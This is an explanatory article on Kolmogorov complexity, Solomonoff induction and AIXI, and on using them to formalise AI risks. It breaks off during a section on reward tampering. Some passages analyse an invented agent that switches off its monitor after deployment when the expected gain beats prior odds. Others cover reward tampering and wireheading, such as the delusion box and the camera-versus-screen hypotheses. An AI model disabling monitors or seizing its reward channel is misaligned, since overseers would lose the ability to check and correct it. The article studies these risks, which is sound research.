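# Using algorithmic information theory to formalise risks from advanced artificial agents

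## What are Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science, dating from the 1960s, that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff induction is the theory's ideal method of prediction. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with decision theory in a mathematical model of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts to collect as much reward as possible. No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, because both average over every possible program.

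A small group of researchers uses these ideas to study the dangers of advanced AI. Most arguments about those dangers are made only in ordinary language. People claim that a capable enough system will seize control of its own reward, or that a system which imitates humans will be safe, and it is often unclear what "capable enough" means or which assumption the conclusion depends on. AIXI has an exact definition, so claims about it can be proved or refuted. But AIXI is an idealised agent, so applying these results to real machines requires a further argument.

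### Kolmogorov complexity

Take two strings of two million bits. The first is "01" a million times over, and the second records two million tosses of a fair coin. Probability theory does not separate them, since a fair coin produces each with exactly the same probability. Yet the first has a very short description ("print 01 a million times"), while the second almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a pair like this to motivate the central definition. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program and so can simulate every other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

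$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Another of Bédard's examples is the first ten billion digits of π. An engineer who looks only at how often each digit occurs finds all ten digits, 0 to 9, equally common and encodes each in about 4 bits, or about 40 billion bits in total. If the receiver has a computer, the sender can instead transmit a formula for π and the number of digits wanted.

Few strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^{n-10} - 1$ programs shorter than $n - 10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

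The definition mentions a particular machine, which looks like a serious defect. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose some other machine $T$ prints $x$ from a program $q$. Put a simulator of $T$ in front of $q$ and the result is a program for $U$ that prints the same string. The simulator has a fixed length, whatever $x$ is. The same trick works in the other direction between any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ (with a mild condition on how efficiently they encode simulated programs), so there is a constant $c$ with

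$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

Bédard puts this in terms of programming languages. The lengths of the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every string. That number may be large. It hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, and a learning agent's behaviour can depend on it.

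A second limitation, which cannot be fixed, is that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has nineteen syllables, yet it seems to describe the number. Suppose a routine could compute $K$. A program could then use that routine in a loop to check all strings in order and print the first with complexity above one million bits. If the routine and the loop took 10,000 bits, and writing the number "one million" into the program took about 40 more, the whole program would be about 10,040 bits long. But it would print a string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction, so the routine cannot exist. People can still find upper bounds on $K$ (a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program for the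 original), but no general method can certify that a bound is the true value.

Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can determine from the program itself where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the values $2^{-\ell(p)}$ sum to at most 1 over all valid programs, so they can serve as probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, who first had the idea of weighting programs this way, did not require them to be self-delimiting, and Bédard shows that Solomonoff's sum goes to infinity.

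### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction uses these lengths to predict how a sequence will continue. A hypothesis $\nu$ is any program that gives a probability for each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, gives two examples. One is a fair coin, for which heads has probability one half whatever came before. The other is a deck of cards in a known order, for which the next card has probability one.

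Each hypothesis then receives a weight. The universal prior sets it at about $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than a rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, describes an equivalent construction that makes the choice look less arbitrary. Feed the universal machine a stream of coin tosses where its program should be. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the chance that the output begins with $x$ is the prior probability of $x$. (Why anyone should prefer short programs at all is a separate dispute.)

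The third step is to average. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ adds up the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to a sequence, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

After the data $x$, the predicted probability that symbol $a$ comes next is $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$. This ratio already takes into account what the data show about each hypothesis $\nu$, because it weights the prediction of $\nu$ by $w(\nu)\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, the posterior weight given by Bayes' rule.

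An example with only two hypotheses shows the arithmetic. Suppose the program for "fair coin" is 5 bits long and the program for "always 1" is 15 (the lengths are invented). Before any data, the odds favour "fair coin" by 1,024 to 1. Each observed 1 has probability one half under "fair coin" and probability one under "always 1", so it halves those odds, offsetting one bit of the difference in program length. After ten 1s, the two hypotheses are equally probable, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 0.75. After twenty, the odds favour "always 1" by 1,024 to 1.

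However, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only when their predictions differ. "Always 1" and "1 for the first thousand steps, then 0" make identical predictions for the first thousand steps, so during those steps the odds between them remain those set by the lengths of their programs.

$\xi$ is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, notes that these programs make $\xi(x0) + \xi(x1)$ strictly less than $\xi(x)$. If they hold 5 per cent of the weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$, the probabilities for the next bit add up to 0.95. An assignment whose total may fall short of 1 is called a semimeasure. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) notes that the shortfall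 is the weight of the programs that output $x$ and no more. We cannot simply exclude these programs, because no algorithm can identify them in general. We can rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, but Hutter notes that we can then no longer approximate them from below by running more and more programs.

### What the mixture guarantees

Everything useful about $\xi$ follows from one inequality, which has an almost trivial proof. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

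$$\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every hypothesis } \nu \text{ and every sequence } x$$

This is dominance. To see its consequence, score a predictor by log-loss: at each step the penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit, and 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The penalties over a whole sequence add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability of the sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality, and reversing the sign, gives

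$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The last term is about $K(\nu)$ and does not depend on the length of the sequence. So if the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, the mixture loses at most about 100 bits more, in total over all time, than a predictor that knew the truth from the start. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the same derivation and adds that the average excess loss per symbol must therefore go to zero. In the 100-bit example, this average is at most about 0.0001 bits after a million symbols.

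In a deterministic world, a predictor that knew the truth would have zero loss, so the guarantee limits the mixture's total loss to about 100 bits over its lifetime. The mixture can therefore give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less at most about 100 times, and a probability of 1/1,024 or less at most about ten times. Hutter credits Solomonoff's 1978 work with a similar bound on squared error. The expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities is less than about $0.69\,K(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true distribution.

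The dominance bound does not assume that the data are random. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states it for a sequence that an adversary may choose, and compares Solomonoff induction with every hypothesis in the mixture. On some sequences, a specialised predictor will do better than Solomonoff induction, but its lead can never exceed the length of its own description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that expects only zeros, which beats Solomonoff induction on a string of zeros.

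Three limits of the guarantee matter a good deal for arguments about risk.

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so it allows the mixture to make one very bad prediction at step one billion. Hutter's 2009 survey also gives a lower bound. The probability of a wrong prediction at time $t$ is at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, so predictions can be poor even late on at times with short descriptions, such as step one billion. A good average therefore provides little assurance if a single error can be fatal.

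The guarantee also covers only prediction. The mixture can predict almost perfectly while its weight remains spread over several hypotheses that have agreed so far but will later make different predictions.

No computable predictor has the same guarantee. Ebtekar and his co-authors note that for any computable predictor, there is another that takes about the same time to run and confidently makes the opposite prediction. The first can do worse than this rival by an unlimited amount. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose KL divergence from the mixture $\xi$ is at most $\eta$ bits, meaning that its expected extra log-loss on sequences drawn from $\xi$ is at most $\eta$. They prove that its squared prediction error in a particular environment $\mu$ is at most of order $\log(1/w(\mu)) + \eta/w(\mu)$. If $\eta$ is a hundredth of a bit, the second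 term is about 10 for a 10-bit environment, comparable to the first term, but about $10^{28}$ for a 100-bit environment.

Li and Teng also show that this is not an artefact of a loose proof. They take a sequence whose opening has very low probability under the mixture, and replace the good predictions after that opening with coin tosses. On average the change adds almost no error, because the opening almost never occurs. In the one environment where it always occurs, the predictions are coin tosses for a very long time. When they average over environments according to the prior, the extra error shrinks to order $\eta$. An approximation can therefore have a small average error and still be useless in a rare situation.

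### AIXI

A predictor watches. An agent also changes what it will see next, and this needs more vocabulary. Time runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is just a number. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the next actions, from the history. The environment is whatever returns observations and rewards, so formally it is a rule that gives their probabilities from the history and the latest action. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ after history $h$ is the reward to expect from then until the end of the agent's life at cycle $m$:

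$$V^\pi_\mu(h) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\,[\,r_k + \dots + r_m \mid h\,]$$

Other versions let the lifetime be infinite and discount later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

If the agent's designer knew the environment, the best policy would be a matter of calculation: work through every possible future and choose the action with the highest value. Hutter's step in 2000 was to put the universal mixture where the unknown environment should be. Write $e_t$ for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ taken together, and $e_{1:m}$ for all of them from the first cycle to the last. Given the actions $a_{1:m}$, the mixture assigns them the weight

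$$\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

and in cycle $k$ AIXI takes the action

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The sum in the first formula runs over programs $q$ that could be the environment, meaning those that, given the actions, reproduce every observation and reward the agent has received so far and then produce the particular future under consideration. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$. In the second formula, the large bracket is the total reward in that future. The "max" signs select the best action at each step, and the "sum" signs average over the observations, which the agent does not choose. The signs alternate because later actions may depend on earlier observations. AIXI thus considers every program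 that fits its experience, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way. The programs are deterministic, but Hutter notes that this excludes nothing, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

AIXI maximises expected reward, so it may choose an action that is rewarded only under the less likely hypothesis, if that reward is large enough. Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle, can press one of two buttons, and has a history that only two programs fit. Under the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the second, which is 11 bits long, the left button gives 0 and the right gives 3. The shorter program has twice the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 2/3 for the left button and 1 for the right. AIXI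 therefore presses the right button.

Dominance carries over to agents, but it guarantees less. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth along the course of action that the agent actually takes. Hutter observed in his first report that convergence is not guaranteed for the alternatives, and AIXI averages over alternatives whenever it plans. It can hold a wrong belief about an action indefinitely if that belief keeps it from trying the action. Hutter nevertheless expected in 2000 that AIXI would be universally optimal, but in his 2009 survey he conceded that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking".

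AIXI is uncomputable for the same reasons as the mixture it contains. Hutter also defined a version limited to programs of length at most $l$ and running time at most $t$. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ when $l$ is 100 bits, so nobody proposes to build it in this form.

### Formalising a risk factor

A risk factor is a property of an agent or its training that makes a harmful outcome more likely. Formalising one starts with an informal claim, such as this invented example: "A system that did not interfere with its monitor in any test may still switch the monitor off after deployment."

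Let hypothesis A be an environment in which switching the monitor off always costs reward. Let B be the same environment with an added clause: after deployment, switching it off earns reward. Everything the agent has met in testing fits both. Suppose the clause adds ten bits. Since A and B agree on the whole history, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favour of A, however long the tests went on. Write $L$ for the value the agent loses by switching the monitor off if A is true, and $G$ for the value it gains if B is true. An agent that maximises expected value under these weights switches the monitor off when

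$$G > 1{,}024 \times L$$

The vague "may" has become a condition on program lengths, weights and values, with assumptions that anyone can list and attack:

- The agent maximises expected value under the universal prior.
- No observation so far distinguishes A from B.
- The extra clause costs ten bits on the chosen universal machine.
- Other hypotheses have too little weight to change the decision.

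Readers who reject one of these assumptions can easily work out the effect. If the clause adds twenty bits, the threshold rises to about a million. On a machine where B is shorter than A, the agent may switch the monitor off for a small gain. If the designers cap rewards so that $G$ can never exceed $1{,}024 \times L$, the claim is false for this agent. The calculation also shows why more tests of the same kind are worthless here, and why a single observation for which A and B make different predictions would decide between them.

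### The history of the programme

Solomonoff published his theory in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) independently arrived at the same measure of complexity. According to Bédard, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a theory of randomness. Leonid Levin and Chaitin introduced self-delimiting programs in the 1970s, and in 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictor converges. By Hutter's account, the theory of induction then made little progress for over twenty years. In 2000 Hutter, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, combined it with Richard Bellman's theory of sequential decisions from the 1950s, and he published a book-length treatment in 2005.

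Work on safety came later. According to the essay *the aixi perspective on ai safety*, Michael Cohen has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, whereas many other theorists of agency have mainly used AIXI as a negative example. The essay defends the model because AIXI pursues only an explicit reward, which makes it hard for a researcher to imagine that it is friendly. A reader objected in the comments that the model does not capture inner alignment, the question of whether training gives a system the goal that its trainers rewarded. AIXI has its goal by definition. The reply was that AIXI still has to learn where reward comes from, so a bad hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave it with a lasting false belief about what produces reward, and from outside this might look much like a wrong goal. That seems right, but it does not cover a trained network that never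 pursued reward, a difference the reply concedes. The series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations* addresses a related complaint, that critics have stated AIXI's limitations only informally, and proposes to formalise those limitations within the theory and fix them where possible.

In 2026 several of these researchers announced AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London. Its core team is Cole Wyeth (founder and executive director), Hutter (research director) and Aram Ebtekar (founding research scientist). The organisation models risk factors and safeguards as properties of variants of AIXI. It is also hiring scientists to test the predicted risk factors, such as deception and the pursuit of power, in experiments on agents built from large language models.

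## How capable can a learning agent be, and can its capability be measured?

Arguments about the dangers of AI often assume a system far more intelligent than people. To examine that assumption, we need a definition of "more intelligent". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built one from the same mathematical ideas as AIXI. They began by summarising many informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

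### The Legg–Hutter measure

Reward stands in for goals. An environment that pays for winning at chess tests chess, and one that pays for leaving a maze tests navigation, so a wide range of environments is also a wide range of goals. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of the policy in $\mu$ from the first cycle onwards. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. They considered discounting future rewards instead, but a fixed discount rate gives the agent a fixed planning horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one.

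Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities made up for this example, and two policies act in them. One policy is a simple learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed its last two actions. The other is a chess program that plays perfectly but is nearly useless in other environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's value | Chess program's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
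| The same one of two buttons always pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternating between the buttons pays | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.069** | **0.008** |

The learner scores more than eight times as high, although it cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter also rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below even a learner that remembers only its latest observation and action.

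Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. The accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, though a polynomial of degree four also fits and gives 58. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

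*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for these weights. The disagreement matters because the weights largely determine the result. In the table, the simplest environment accounts for over 80 per cent of the learner's score. If our world takes 100 bits to specify, it can add at most about $10^{-30}$ to any score, so an agent could fail completely in it with almost no effect on its score.

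### AIXI as the upper limit

A policy's score is a weighted sum of its values in all environments, and the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is a sum of the environments with the same weights. The score is therefore the policy's value in the mixture, $\Upsilon(\pi) = V^\pi_\xi$. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in $\xi$, so it has the highest possible score, provided the agent and the measure use the same universal machine.

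Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations, so it is unsurprising that AIXI gets the top score. Hutter acknowledged in 2009 that one may simply regard AIXI as optimal by construction. The top score also doesn't mean that AIXI earns the most reward in every environment. A perfect chess program can beat AIXI at chess, because AIXI first has to learn that it is playing chess.

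*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to put human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, with AIXI as the endpoint. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. The standard for comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

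They say they do not use the score literally. A continuous scale lets them discuss progress from AGI to ASI without setting an exact threshold for either. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure. To compare AIXI with a trained model, we would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

The endpoint marks the top of the scale, but nobody knows where people are on it. In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought that the human score might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and that it was hard to know without experiments. We also don't know how far up the scale a real computer could get. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below, but Genewein and colleagues concede that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

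### Estimating the score of a real system

No program can compute the score exactly, since the formula contains $K$. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) began to investigate whether such a test could work on real agents.

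Other papers have changed the measure to make it usable. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and a difficulty weight for each, which brings back the choice of tasks and weights that the universal prior was supposed to settle. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) keeps the link to program length, but uses a language model as the reference machine for a C-test, a type of complexity-based intelligence test from the 1990s.

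In principle, a computable policy can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in every possible history of the first $k$ steps, where $k$ is large enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. But the table grows exponentially with $k$, and no single program can fill it in for every $k$. A more interesting possibility is a short, general algorithm with nearly the same power.

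### Why very general predictors are complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no such algorithm exists in the simpler case of prediction. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any computable predictor $p$, a second program can run $p$ at every step and output the opposite of what $p$ predicts, so that $p$ gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is $p$ with some fixed instructions added, so if those instructions take $c$ bits, the sequence has complexity at most $K(p) + c$.

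Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It cannot learn the sequence just described, so that sequence must have complexity above $n$. Hence $K(p) + c > n$, or

$$K(p) > n - c$$

With $c = 50$, for example, a 500-bit predictor must fail on some sequence of at most 550 bits.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can output the opposite of its predictions. The same argument proves that it is uncomputable, as Leike and Hutter show in another 2015 paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If a program could compute the mixture's predictions, a second program could always output the bit with the lower predicted probability. The mixture would then give the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which eventually falls below the lower bound that dominance guarantees for any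 computable sequence.

A predictor of about $n$ bits is also enough. Legg's predictor contains the number $h$ of programs up to $n$ bits long that never stop producing output. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough output to include that bit, then copies the bit from one that agrees with the data so far. Once the data are long enough, those $h$ programs are exactly the ones that never stop producing output. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, and no general method can compute $h$.

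This theorem rules out a short computable program that learns to predict every simple sequence, but it does not show that a system able to cope with our world must be complex. Short predictors can learn *some* sequences of enormous complexity. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any random string followed by endless zeros. The sequences that do demand a complex predictor take extremely long to generate. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. If nature produces our observations faster than that, a short algorithm can learn to predict them in the limit, though it would need an impossible amount of computing. For predictors with limited time, the original argument returns in another form, since flipping a bit takes almost no computation.

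Legg's second theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. The argument resembles Berry's paradox. Given a system of axioms that proves only true statements, a program can search through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then print $p$. Say the axioms and the search routine take 900 bits, and $n$ is 1,000, which takes about 20 more bits to write. If the search succeeded, a program of about 920 bits would have printed $p$. But with $c = 50$, the first theorem puts the complexity of $p$ above 950 bits. The search must therefore fail, so no such proof exists, even though such predictors exist.

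The numbers here are invented, but Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms and machines. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to reinforcement learners, since they have to predict their rewards. The second theorem rules out proving that a computable system will eventually learn everything up to a high complexity, but proofs about narrower properties of a given system remain possible.

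### How a bad universal machine changes the ranking

The scores so far assume a fixed universal machine. Changing the machine does limited harm to a predictor, but it also changes the weights in the score, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. If the new machine has chess built in as a 1-bit program and every other program is four bits longer, the chess program scores about 0.5 across the three toy environments and the learner about 0.004, reversing their earlier order.

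Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected only minor effects for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter show that a change of machine can bring AIXI's score close to zero. Suppose that AIXI, on some machine, would first press the left button. In one environment, that first action leads to reward 0 for ever, while any other first action leads to reward 1 for ever. A new prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all environments in their old proportions. This prior is still universal, because the definition requires only that every computable environment have a positive weight. Under the new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

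An AIXI using the new prior would avoid the left button, so this example shows only that the agent and the measure need to share a prior. The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying because it affects the agent's own beliefs. It is described below, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", and a small number $\varepsilon$, say 0.01.
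2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first departure from $\pi$ it pays nothing, for ever. Leike and Hutter call this trap "hell".
3. Form a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight through $\xi$.
4. Let the agent follow $\pi$ for any length of time. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ have made identical predictions, no observation has changed the odds between them. The share of belief in $\xi$ is still $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099.
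5. Compare the agent's options. If it departs from $\pi$, it expects nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, which makes at most 0.0099 overall. If it keeps to $\pi$, it expects whatever $\pi$ is worth under the original mixture.

The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. It will keep pressing left for 2 per cent of the maximum reward even if pressing right would yield the maximum, and it never collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

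In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If its prior makes AIXI expect punishment for departing from a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, fewer than random guessing would. The expected punishment has no effect if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it comes too late to matter. But for an agent that looks further ahead, they prove that for any computable policy and any desired accuracy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value match the policy's in every environment. Since some computable policies score close to the minimum, an AIXI with the wrong prior can also score close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior.

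The same change harms a predictor far less than it can harm the agent, which can lose nearly all its reward. The new mixture is always at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the old one, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a predictor that used it would incur at most about eight extra bits of loss over its whole lifetime.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the problem can arise without an environment like $\nu$, which, unusually, imitates the whole mixture. He gives each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes it if it deviates, and he puts much more weight on the twin than on the original. So the problem affects Bayesian agents much more widely, if we allow any reweighting of their hypotheses.

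Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. On their machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, and each 1 swaps the two actions at the corresponding step. Averaged over all settings of those bits, every action has the same consequences, so every policy is optimal. The machine is plainly contrived, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

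### Why Pareto optimality does not help

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, whichever universal Turing machine is used to define it. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved this in 2002, and for some years researchers treated it as evidence that AIXI was a good agent.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, and 0 at every later step otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.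 The policy "always press left" is therefore Pareto optimal. The result may still hold in a smaller class of environments, because the environment in the proof needs only finitely many states.

### Which claims about capability survive

Solomonoff induction's error bounds hold on any universal machine, with a constant that depends on the machine. AIXI's predictions about the results of the actions it actually takes also converge on any universal machine. But the dogmatic agent has that guarantee too, and it predicts the reward for pressing left very accurately.

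Other claims hold only relative to a prior. No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, even if that prior is dogmatic. In 2007, Legg and Hutter made the stronger claim that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Their examples included bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The claim is false for AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which can stay for ever with any slot machine that pays something. A version of it does hold for a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon grows without limit and which considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, environments in which no mistake is permanent. Extra exploration can also overcome a bad prior, but it involves some very dangerous experiments.

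The ranking of agents depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines the prior. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores very close to the maximum under some universal prior. Anyone who argues that a "sufficiently intelligent" agent will behave in a certain way must therefore specify the prior used to measure intelligence, since two agents with nearly maximal scores under different priors may act in opposite ways.

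These proofs show that deliberately bad machines exist, not that AIXI would be dogmatic on a machine based on an ordinary programming language. The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. We might require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. But we would then have to choose the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter note, and some dogmas would still be possible. By their calculation, simulating the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only a few bits, and the reverse takes little more than the description of the policy and $\varepsilon$, plus a fixed overhead. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine by weighting each machine according to how easily the others simulate it, but the weights never settle into a stable distribution. Hutter's 2009 survey calls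 identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

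## Will an agent trained by reward interfere with the reward?

AIXI maximises a number that reaches it through some physical channel, such as a keyboard, a camera or a memory cell. Its equations do not specify what that number should represent, so there is a long-standing worry that a capable enough agent will seize the channel and neglect the task. Gaining reward by interfering with the process that delivers it is usually called reward tampering.

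### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau added such a channel to a model based on AIXI. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent and lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. If the world returns a reward of 0.2, the agent can set the box to change it to 1. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* explains that an agent that maximises reward will do this whatever happens to the rest of the world, because its utility depends only on its inputs.

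Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. One pursues a fixed goal, and can use the box to show itself the observation that counts as success. Another tries to predict its inputs, and can use the box to make them constant and therefore easy to predict. The third seeks knowledge, and is the only one with no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the reward maximiser to a rat that pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain, in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner. Reward tampering is also called wireheading, after experiments of this kind.

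The conclusion follows almost immediately if the agent has a delusion box and knows what it does. But a real agent isn't given a device whose function it already knows. In its experience, doing the task well has always gone together with reward, so to interfere with its reward, it would first have to suspect that one can occur without the other. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent would suspect this, test it and act on the result.

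### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Their main example sets aside the problem of deciding what is good by assuming a magic box. The box has a screen that always shows the correct number, from 0 to 1, for how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. They hope the agent will learn which actions improve the world.

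In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form about its reward. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the screen, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. The agent could also form other hypotheses of this type, such as that reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera.

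So far the camera has always read the screen correctly, so both hypotheses fit the past rewards equally well, and their relative odds are still the prior odds. To test which is right, somebody has to hold a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the screen and the camera. The box hypothesis predicts that the reward won't change, while the camera hypothesis predicts that it will be the number on the paper.

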